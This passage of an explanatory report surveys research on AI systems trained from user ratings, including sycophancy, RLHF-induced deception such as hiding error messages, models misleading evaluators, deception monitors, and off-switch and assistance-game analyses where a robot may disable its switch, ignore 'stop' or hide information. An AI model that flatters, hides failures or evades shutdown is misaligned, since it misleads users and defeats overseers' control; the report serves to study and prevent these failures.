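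The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and more recent data. Each change seemed beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

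The rollback is good evidence that real ratings can favour a worse system, because users' approval persuaded OpenAI to release it. The evidence that thumbs-up data caused the change is weaker, because OpenAI didn't report an experiment that removed this reward and kept everything else the same. OpenAI also didn't show that the model singled out susceptible users, although it mentioned cases where stored memories of a user made the sycophancy worse.

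Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI proposed a different remedy in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people grow tired of flattery, as they do of clickbait. But it could strengthen the incentive to change people in ways that keep them satisfied, as the system did with Bob.

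### What studies of real users have found

People can prefer an adviser that makes them behave worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one became 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, than those who used the other. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

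Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 participants in the version published in *Science*. The researchers designed the chatbots to be sycophantic, so the studies show what behaviour ratings would reward but not what training on those ratings would produce. The effects remained after the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so they are probably not confined to a vulnerable minority. In the invented example, once more than 46% of users are susceptible, the best policy is to flatter everyone, and the system does not need to target susceptible users.

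*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. Software classified 1.5 million conversations, without showing the researchers the text, to find those that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of several crises at once.

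In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true even of conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But users who regretted sending a message the chatbot wrote for them gave ratings well below average. Ratings therefore seem to reflect only the harm that users notice.

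Sharma and colleagues also examined 3,850 conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence. Some users asked the chatbot about routine choices, such as whether to shower or eat first, and became distressed about message limits. About a quarter seemed to have lost or rejected other sources of support. The study can't show whether the chatbot made these people dependent, because people without support may be more likely to turn to one. It cites two randomised trials of sustained use, neither of which found a lasting benefit to psychological or social health.

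Losing a skill is not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues gave the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The loss matters more when the person came to learn that skill, as with the Turkish students who did worse at mathematics after practising with ChatGPT. People also disagree about sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions about ChatGPT and found that about 9% expressed serious concerns about sycophancy, but some users valued the emotional support.

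Sycophancy can also develop without a reward from users. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, treats sycophancy as a predictable result of training on preferences that reward affirmation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After the models were trained to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

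This is strong evidence against the idea that preference training creates most sycophancy, at least in these three models. It is less informative about systems that keep learning from their own users. The models in the study learned from datasets their developers had prepared, so they could not learn which of their own users rewarded flattery.

### Do simulated users and short conversations exaggerate the risk?

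The simulations by Williams and colleagues were unrealistic in several ways. The booking tool always failed, and users who followed harmful advice enjoyed the result. The researchers acknowledged these problems and said they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. The chatbot was also trained mainly on ratings, whereas OpenAI combines ratings with other rewards, such as those for correct and safe answers.

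An experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that a broader reward reduces the incentive. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a user's judgement and generated 32 replies to each. They then chose among the replies using a standard preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer. This one had also been trained to favour honest and harmless replies. Selecting replies this way barely changed the share of harmful ones. Raw thumbs-up ratings would probably have favoured harmful replies, so the preference model was an improvement, but it provided no real protection.

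The result with 2% of users requires only a small group who reliably reward harmful behaviour, even if most people don't behave like the simulated users. Real susceptible people may be less consistent, or may seldom rate their conversations, but a large service could still collect enough evidence. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback, 2% of whom would be 10 million people. If they each had one conversation a week and 3% of those conversations were rated, the company would receive 300,000 ratings a week from this group.

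There is much less evidence about longer conversations. Williams and colleagues trained mainly on conversations of one or two turns. When they tried up to ten turns, they found no significant increase in harm. They attributed this to unstable training, so the theory that planning further ahead makes manipulation worse remains untested in language models.

Measuring only short conversations could make the risk look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose a susceptible user in the invented example stays for 20 turns when the chatbot answers plainly, giving a total reward of 12. If flattery makes them lose trust and leave after ten turns, it earns only 9.5, so a system that plans over the whole period will answer plainly. If flattery instead makes them attached and they stay for 40 turns, it earns 38, so the system will flatter them. Which case is more realistic depends on how people respond over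 weeks or months, which neither the simulations nor Cheng and colleagues' single conversations measured.

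## What happens when users rate results they cannot fully check?

The models described so far treat the system as uncertain about the user, but users are often uncertain about the system too when they rate its results. A caller who hears that a restaurant has step-free access can't tell whether the system checked, and a student may not know enough to judge an explanation. They rate what they believe happened, so a system can raise its reward by changing that belief, without improving the result or changing what the user wants.

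*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what this means for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to score well on that model.

### What the training maximises

Let s be everything that happened in a session, G(s) its true value to the user, and o the part that the user saw. The user has a belief B(s′ | o) about what happened, so to them the session looks like it is worth:

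G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′), summing over every session s′ that might have happened

Ordinary RLHF treats the user's choices as if the user had seen everything, so it learns G_obs instead of G. It therefore favours the policy with the highest J_obs, the average of G_obs over the sessions the policy produces. The user would want the policy with the highest J, which is the same average for G.

The gap between J_obs and J equals the average amount by which the user overestimates sessions, minus the average amount by which they underestimate them. If a policy looks better than the best one but is really worse, it must have widened that gap. Lang and colleagues defined two ways of doing so:

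- Deceptive inflation: the policy makes the user overestimate its results more than the best policy would, and looks better as a result.
- Overjustification: the policy makes the user underestimate its results less than the best policy would, but leaves the user worse off.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" (Lang et al., 2024) proves that if RLHF selects a worse policy over the best one, the worse policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, but not that the system intends to deceive anyone.

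### Hiding an error message

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver for a user who sees only a log. The assistant can then stop, or it can try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver, either normally or with a command that hides error messages.

The driver is worth 1 point and a successful CUDA installation adds 10. A failure that appears in the log subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 6. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping early, so a user who sees nothing about CUDA has to guess which happened. The table shows two cases with different chances of success and different levels of suspicion. Suspicion is the probability the user assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

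| Policy | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | How it looks | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If trying CUDA has a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to try it and log any error. A logged failure has a total reward of −4, which the user estimates correctly. A hidden failure has a total reward of −5, but the user estimates it at −2 because they think the assistant may have stopped. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation.

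A user who is more than 83% suspicious would prevent this, because logging errors then looks better than hiding them. Suspicion causes a different problem when CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. The best policy is then to stop, but a user who is 90% suspicious takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. The assistant therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the error message would show that it isn't hiding anything. This overjustification loses the user 3.5 points.

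Making the user less suspicious wouldn't fix the 10% case, because trying CUDA with errors hidden produces either a visible success or the same log as stopping. It can therefore look better than stopping but never worse.

The problem would disappear if the user knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, since the average rating would then be correct. Lang and colleagues considered this unrealistic.

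### Can training correct for what the user saw?

One remedy is to model the user's belief and work back from the ratings to the true values. Lang and colleagues showed that this can fail even if the training system knows the user's belief exactly and has unlimited ratings. Suppose two possible valuations of sessions differ by D(s). Both predict exactly the same ratings if:

Σ B(s | o) D(s) = 0 for every observation o, summing over every session s

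The CUDA example has this problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Suppose the user thinks the two settings are equally likely when they see that log. The ratings then reveal only the average value of a success, which is 10. They are consistent with the true values of 10 and 10, but also with a success being worth 0 when errors are logged and 20 when they are hidden. An assistant that inferred 0 and 20 would hide errors, and further ratings based on the same logs could not correct it.

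Sometimes the ratings are enough to infer the value of each outcome. In another of the paper's examples, the user can't tell whether the assistant installed a package silently or skipped it. The value of skipping it can be inferred from other logs, which leaves only one possible value for the silent installation. In cases like this, small errors in the model of the user's belief cause only small errors in the inferred values.

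Lang and colleagues tested the method in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong policy. Modelling the user's belief led to the best policy in three of them, but they attributed one of these successes to luck because the true values were still ambiguous. In the fourth, the assistant continued to hide errors.

These simulations used a made-up user whose beliefs the researchers could write down, but a real system would have to estimate its user's beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that its guarantee fails if the assumed model of belief can't represent the true one. A restaurant phone line at least has a record of everything it told the caller and a short list of facts that matter. For open-ended conversation, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) considered it unworkable to list the possible beliefs in advance (*Mitigating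 Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*).

### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known human study of this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge the models' answers before and after training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. The researchers trained one version on judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. During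 training, the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
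| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become less careful. The evaluators' explanations suggest that the trained model had become better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Its programs were harder to read, so the students depended more on their own tests. One faulty program passed all four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

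When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actually being correct instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the original reward caused the problem, rather than RLHF itself.

### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. The code also cut the passages so short during training that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. When the researchers reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter almost every time.

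The researchers then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. With the newer model but the old shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with people. The programming task had a milder version of the fault, with about a third of the problems cut short. Wen's group replied that the missing information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. But their paper hadn't mentioned it, and a person given the passage and three minutes can check far more than a reward model without the passage.

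The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained to sound convincing. But they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model, because the model tested could hardly learn to answer correctly. The replication also suggests that when a model and its judge have enough information, the model can earn reward more easily by being honest.

Chandna and colleagues accepted that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They also distinguished ordinary users, like the callers and students in this report, from paid annotators, whom a developer can give documents and time.

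### The caller and the student

Suppose a caller asks whether a restaurant has step-free access, and the system's database doesn't include that information. A correct answer is worth 10 points to the caller and a wrong one −10. Admitting that it doesn't know is worth 4, because the caller can then phone the restaurant. If 60% of restaurants have step-free access, a confident "yes" is worth 2 on average. But a caller who believes such answers are right 95% of the time will value it at 9, so ratings at the end of the call reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Callers in the Cambridge trial made this kind of mistake when they overestimated how often the learned BUDS policy had succeeded.

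A distrustful caller creates the opposite problem. Suppose the system has checked and knows the answer is yes, but the caller gives a plain "yes" only a 65% chance of being right. The answer is worth 10 points but seems to the caller to be worth only 3. If reading out the restaurant's full access statement would convince the caller but waste 2 points' worth of their time, the longer answer is worth 8 and seems to be worth 8. Ratings then favour the long answer although the short one is better, which is called overjustification.

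A student is in a weaker position, because judging an explanation requires some of the knowledge it is meant to provide. A tutor that says "turn the second fraction upside down and multiply" may sound clearer than one that explains why this works. If the student rates the first tutor highly because they think they now understand division, the rating rewards deceptive inflation. Overjustification might occur when a tutor shows every line of its working to look thorough and leaves no time for practice. Lang and colleagues gave a similar example of a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing past work, when 15 minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

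### Rating the outcome instead of the conversation

A developer could wait until after the restaurant visit to ask the caller for a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a faster version, in which the rater sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating. Without the simulation, their raters mispredicted the outcome, whereas those of Lang and colleagues didn't know what had already happened. Both kinds of mistake reward a system for raising false hopes.

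The chatbots advised simulated users on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products but the user could not. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one.

When users rated the shopping conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the products had 8K screens, when none did. When users gave their ratings after learning whether their purchase met their needs, both satisfaction and the true score rose, and the chatbot admitted that no product was suitable. The restaurant and course tasks showed a similar pattern. A study with human participants also favoured the chatbots trained on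 these later ratings, but most of the evidence comes from language models playing the users.

Simulated outcomes remove much of the incentive to mislead, because nothing the chatbot tells the user changes the simulated result. But they can still be wrong if the simulator's information is wrong. For example, if a database wrongly lists step-free access, the simulated visit will go well even though the real one won't.

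Delayed ratings work less well for students. A student who fails a test months after a bad explanation may not connect the two, so a tutoring system needs the test score rather than the student's opinion of the lesson. Delayed ratings can also mislead if the system has changed what the user wants in the meantime.

### Having an expert check the record

Some errors never become obvious to the user, such as the system's failure to mention a cheaper ticket. An expert with the full record could find them, but checking every session would be expensive. Lang and colleagues suggested mixing a few full checks with many cheap ratings.

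The CUDA example shows how many checks this might take. With a 50% chance of success, hiding errors looks 1 point better than logging them. If the developer checks sessions at random and uses the true value of those sessions as the reward, hiding errors earns less reward on average than logging them only when more than two thirds of sessions are checked. Adding a penalty for each hidden failure that a check finds lowers this fraction. With a penalty of more than 17 points, checking one session in ten is enough.

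This calculation assumes that the expert always recognises a hidden failure. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had relevant experience and the full passage, but still accepted many wrong answers with three minutes to check each one. An auditor therefore needs enough time and should check the system's actions directly instead of relying on its account of them.

Li and colleagues automated part of this work. One language model, the monitor, reads the full record of a session and reports any deception. A separate verifier then checks the report against the record. The system loses reward for deception that the verifier confirms, and the monitor loses reward for false accusations and missed deception. As in the CUDA calculation, the penalty must exceed what the system gains by deceiving.

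In tests that included web search and online shopping, this method reduced deception more than the best existing methods, even when the monitor was less capable than the system it was checking. The tests used small models of four to eight billion parameters. The method depends on a verifier that can usually tell a true report from a false one. Telling them apart is easier when the record shows whether the system looked something up than when someone must judge whether an explanation will help a particular student.

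## Is a system safer if it treats the user's goal as unknown?

Delayed ratings and expert checks make a system's score more accurate, but the system still maximises a score. Another proposal is for the system to maximise the user's own reward function without knowing what that function is. The system starts with a belief about what the user wants and treats everything the user says and does as evidence.

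A chatbot trained on thumbs-up clicks is rewarded for the click itself. If it instead treats the user's goal as unknown, its reward depends on what the user wants, and a click is only evidence of that. Suppose flattered users click thumbs-up 90% of the time, whether or not the answer helped them. A system that knows this can't learn from a flattered user's click whether the answer helped, so it gains nothing by flattering people to get clicks. But a system that wrongly assumes people click only when it has helped them will conclude that flattery helps.

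### From hidden goals to assistance games

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that watches a person work towards a goal and takes turns with them to act. The assistant can see everything except the goal, and the reward measures how well things go for the person. Fern and colleagues called this a hidden-goal MDP.

The researchers tested the idea on 12 computer science students with two simple games. In the first, players crossed a grid of 49 cells to fetch something, and had to open a door before each move. The assistant opened the door it expected the player to need next. Two versions reduced the players' actions by 51% and 55%, compared with the fewest they would have needed alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the second game, players cooked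 one of eight recipes, and the two versions saved 54% and 64%. They did not let the assistant pour ingredients, because nobody could undo that.

Exact planning is as hard here as in other POMDPs, but an assistant can do well by simply helping, at each step, with the action the person is most likely to need. Suppose there are eight equally likely goals, and each calls for one definite action at every step. Each wrong guess then rules out at least half of the remaining goals, so the assistant can guess wrong at most three times.

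The proof behind this rule assumes that the user is competent, always accepts useful help, and is never harmed by unhelpful help. In an earlier abstract, Fern and colleagues listed people with dementia among those an assistant might help, but all three assumptions failed in the COACH trial. Participants lost track of the task, ignored most of the correct prompts, and sometimes repeated finished steps after a false alarm.

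Fern and colleagues treated the user's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the user a second player. The user and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the user knows. Researchers now usually call this model an assistance game.

The original name refers to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers someone's reward function from their behaviour. That method usually assumes that people act as efficiently as they can, which rules out teaching. In an assistance game, the person gains when the robot understands them, so they may do better by acting less efficiently if that reveals more about what they want.

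In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees what they made and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Someone acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would take this as a sign that they prefer paperclips and make 90 more, for a total of 47.84. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.04 less. But a robot that expects to be taught will infer that they have no strong preference and make 50 of each, for a total of 51.

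### How the game becomes a POMDP

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a POMDP can represent any such game. Its hidden states are the combinations of a world state and a value of θ, and the robot's belief about θ contains everything it needs from the past. Planning is difficult because there are so many actions, each combining a robot action with a rule specifying what the person does for every possible θ. With ten goals and five actions open to the person, there are 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that avoids this exponential growth and also works when the person is not fully rational.

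The problem is simpler if the designer fixes how the person behaves and asks only for the robot's best response. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit Shah and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) with showing that this is an ordinary single-agent POMDP. If π(h | s, θ) is the probability that a person with goal θ does h in situation s, the parts are:

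- The state is the pair (s, θ). The robot sees s but not θ, which never changes.
- The actions are the robot's own.
- The transition model combines the effects of the robot's action with those of the person's, weighting each thing the person might do by π.
- The observation is what the person did, so π is also the observation model.
- The reward is the shared reward, R(s, h, a; θ), where a is the robot's action.

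After each action by the person, the belief update is:

b′(θ) = η · π(h | s, θ) · b(θ)

The robot arm that inferred which object a joystick user wanted worked in much this way. A designer who treats the goal as unknown therefore still has to make assumptions about the user. Instead of specifying what the user wants, the designer has to specify, or learn from data, how people behave for each goal they might have.

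### The off-switch argument

A robot with a fixed objective can gain by disabling its off switch, even if nobody gave it a drive to survive, because it can't achieve the objective once someone has switched it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined whether uncertainty about the objective removes this incentive.

Suppose a robot is considering an action equally likely to be worth +3 or −2 to the user. It can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and let the user decide. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average. If the user always judges correctly, they will allow the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The robot gains from leaving its off switch alone because the user's decision contains information the robot lacks. Asking the voicemail caller a question was worthwhile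 for the same reason.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the user judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

People make mistakes, however. If the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth:

0.5 × (1 − e) × 3 − 0.5 × e × 2 = 1.5 − 2.5e

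This is more than 0.5 only while e is below 0.4. The limit also depends on how confident the robot is:

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 2.75 | 2.85 | 3.4% |
| 0.99 | 2.95 | 2.97 | 0.7% |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0% |

As the robot learns more about the user, it has less reason to defer. If its confidence is justified, it gets better results on average by bypassing a person who makes more mistakes than it does. But people need an off switch most when the robot's confidence is unjustified, and the robot can't distinguish the two cases from its own calculation.

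A designer could keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The original analysis also made specific assumptions about the robot's uncertainty and the user's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called these typically unrealistic and worked out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied a person with limited reasoning ability who sends the system a message about their preferences. They again found that a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what the person wants.

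Uncertainty is necessary in that model but not always enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. They added that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the child's judgement.

They also pointed out that the user is the robot's only source of information in their game. Suppose the robot could disable the switch, run a test that reveals whether the action is good, and then decide. That would be worth 1.5 however often the user makes mistakes. Deferring to a user who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 1.25, so the robot would disable the switch.

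### When the robot's model of the user is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey objects that the argument depends on the robot having a correct model. In the same example, suppose the action has an even chance of being good, but a programming error sets the robot's initial belief that it is good to 0.99. The user is wrong 5% of the time, and the robot's model includes this error rate. The robot calculates that acting is worth 2.95 and deferring 2.82, so it acts. Given the true odds, acting is worth 0.5 and deferring about 1.38.

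Even a direct instruction to stop might not stop the robot. After one "stop", its belief that the action is good falls from 0.99 to 0.84, so continuing still has an expected gain of about 2.2. A second "stop" would lower the belief to 0.22 and make the robot stop, provided it treats the two instructions as independent evidence. If it assumes that the user is repeating the same mistake, the second instruction does not change its belief. If the robot initially gave zero probability to the action being bad, no number of instructions would make it stop.

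Designers could give every plausible goal some initial probability. This helps with errors like the one in the example, but not with a goal the designers never thought of, such as not wanting to use soap. They could also build a stop command that works whatever the robot believes, so that stopping depends on one small part of the system working correctly rather than on the whole model. The rest of the system could still gain reward by keeping people from using the command, so designers would have to prevent that too.

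*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids inferring a goal, because even a slightly wrong reward function can lead to serious harm. Its assistant tries to increase the person's "empowerment", roughly how much influence their actions have over what happens next. This may suit a wheelchair user who wants to keep their options open, but it is less suitable for someone who has lost track of how to wash their hands and needs help finishing the task more than extra options.

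### When the user and the system know different things

The off-switch argument also assumes that the user knows enough to judge the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) studies what happens when the user and the system each have private information.

For example, suppose a system can move a patient's hospital appointment forward. The system knows whether the earlier slot is with the right specialist, and only the patient knows whether they are free. These are the values of moving the appointment:

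| | Patient is free | Patient is busy |
|---|---|---|
| Right specialist | +4 | +1 |
| Another doctor | +1 | −2 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the system always asks but can't tell the patient which doctor they would see, a busy patient will refuse, because the move is worth −0.5 to them on average. This policy has an average value of 1.25. If the system instead moves the appointment without asking when the right specialist is available, and asks otherwise, the average rises to 1.5. So the system does better by sometimes not giving the patient a choice, even when the patient reasons perfectly and the system is optimised only for the patient's benefit.

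Telling the patient which doctor is available would solve this. They could then refuse only the moves that are bad for them, and always asking would also be worth 1.5. But the patient would have to believe the system, and users often can't check what it tells them.

A helpful system can also have a reason to hide information. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues examined this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024). Suppose a booking service can tell callers about a voucher worth 5 points today at the local Chinese restaurant. Half its callers prefer Chinese food and half prefer Italian, and each caller values their favourite 2 points more. If the service mentions the voucher, everyone chooses Chinese and it learns nothing about their tastes. If it hides the voucher, callers reveal their tastes by choosing their favourite, but those who prefer Italian lose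 3 points today, an average loss of 1.5 across all callers.

If the service then has to make ten more bookings for each caller without asking, knowing their favourite saves an average of 1 point per booking, or 10 in total. Hiding the voucher therefore gains 8.5 points per caller. The callers benefit on balance, but many would still object if they found out.

The service could remove the incentive by mentioning the voucher and asking callers what they normally prefer. People with dementia may not be able to answer, so a system for them would have a stronger incentive to arrange what they see.

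### A test in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only small assistance games, with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a version of Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Each block that either of them places or removes correctly earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

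An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing in this game, because it didn't know the plan and got most blocks wrong at first. Laidlaw and colleagues developed AssistanceZero, which separates inferring the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions.

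Before that, the researchers had tried to help the standard algorithm by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The shared reward removes this incentive because a correct block earns the same reward no matter who places it.

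Training also required a simulated person, and the quality of the assistant depended heavily on the simulation. Two reward-maximising models produced the worst assistants. They had built at least 96% of a house after five minutes, while real people had built 42%. The best simulations combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions, and one of them had built 44% after five minutes.

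With that simulated builder, the AssistanceZero assistant placed about a quarter of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced them only to 241.

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with three different assistants, in varying order:

| Assistant | Average helpfulness (from 1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 1.7 |
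| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

This is good evidence that an assistance game can work with a very large number of goals. The imitation-trained assistant was a weak baseline, since its final stage of training used only nine sessions with a human helper. The researchers didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human ratings, which would have been hard to set up in this game. The claim that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive therefore still has only theoretical support. The participants also had the plan in front of them, so they always knew what they wanted.

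Laidlaw and colleagues suggested training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed it. Deceiving the simulated user wouldn't help the chatbot, because the judge would be given the real task. The method would work only if the judge could recognise a good result and the simulated user behaved like real users.

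Two papers from 2026 focus on making the games easier to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* plans as if the robot will know the person's goal after one step, much like the shared-control method for robot arms. This is usually too optimistic, but it is exact when the person's first action identifies their goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) studies an assistant that interacts with the same person many times and sees only what the person does. It gives the first efficient algorithms proven to make the pair's results approach those of the best joint strategy. Even a perfect solution to the game would depend on how accurately the game represents the person.

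### Users who have dementia or are still learning

The off-switch calculation makes a system defer to people it considers competent and overrule people it considers confused. Whether it accepts a refusal from a user with dementia therefore depends on its estimate of their awareness. COACH placed participant S3 in its most impaired category, although S3 washed their hands almost without help. Suppose a system assumes that someone in that category makes the wrong decision half the time. With the earlier rewards of +3 and −2, deferring appears to be worth 0.25 and acting 0.5, so the system ignores a refusal. If the person is really wrong only 10% of the time, deferring is actually worth 1.25.

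Assuming that users are teaching the system can also lead to worse results. In the paperclip example, suppose someone strongly prefers paperclips, with θ at 0.9, but makes one of each because they forgot what they had already made. The robot infers that they have no strong preference and makes 50 of each. That is worth 50 to them, while 90 paperclips would have been worth 81.

Other users don't yet know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studied a person who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from experience how good each one is. In simulations, a system that correctly modelled this learning helped most types of user. A system that assumed users already knew their preferences could leave them worse off than with no help. For example, if someone tries Thai food to find out whether they like it, such a system might assume they already do and keep booking Thai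 restaurants.

Assistance games usually define θ as fixed, so they don't settle which preferences should count when a user's preferences change. Even when the goal is fixed, the user's behaviour may not reveal it. Suppose a student asks a tutor for the answer to every homework question. The student may only want to finish, or may want to learn and believe that reading answers is how to do it. If both kinds of student are equally likely to make the request, the request doesn't change the tutor's belief about the student's goal. Unless the tutor asks what that goal is, its response will depend on the designer's initial probabilities.

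## What are the risks of estimating a person's mental state?

Every system described so far needs a model of its user. These models estimate ordinary facts, such as which restaurant a caller wants, but also facts a person might tell only a doctor or a close friend.

| Hidden variable | Example | Evidence used | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What a caller to the Cambridge systems wanted | The speech recogniser's output | Yes in trials, because the researchers had set the task |
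| Intention | Where a wheelchair user was going | Joystick movements | Only on the simulated trips used to build the model |
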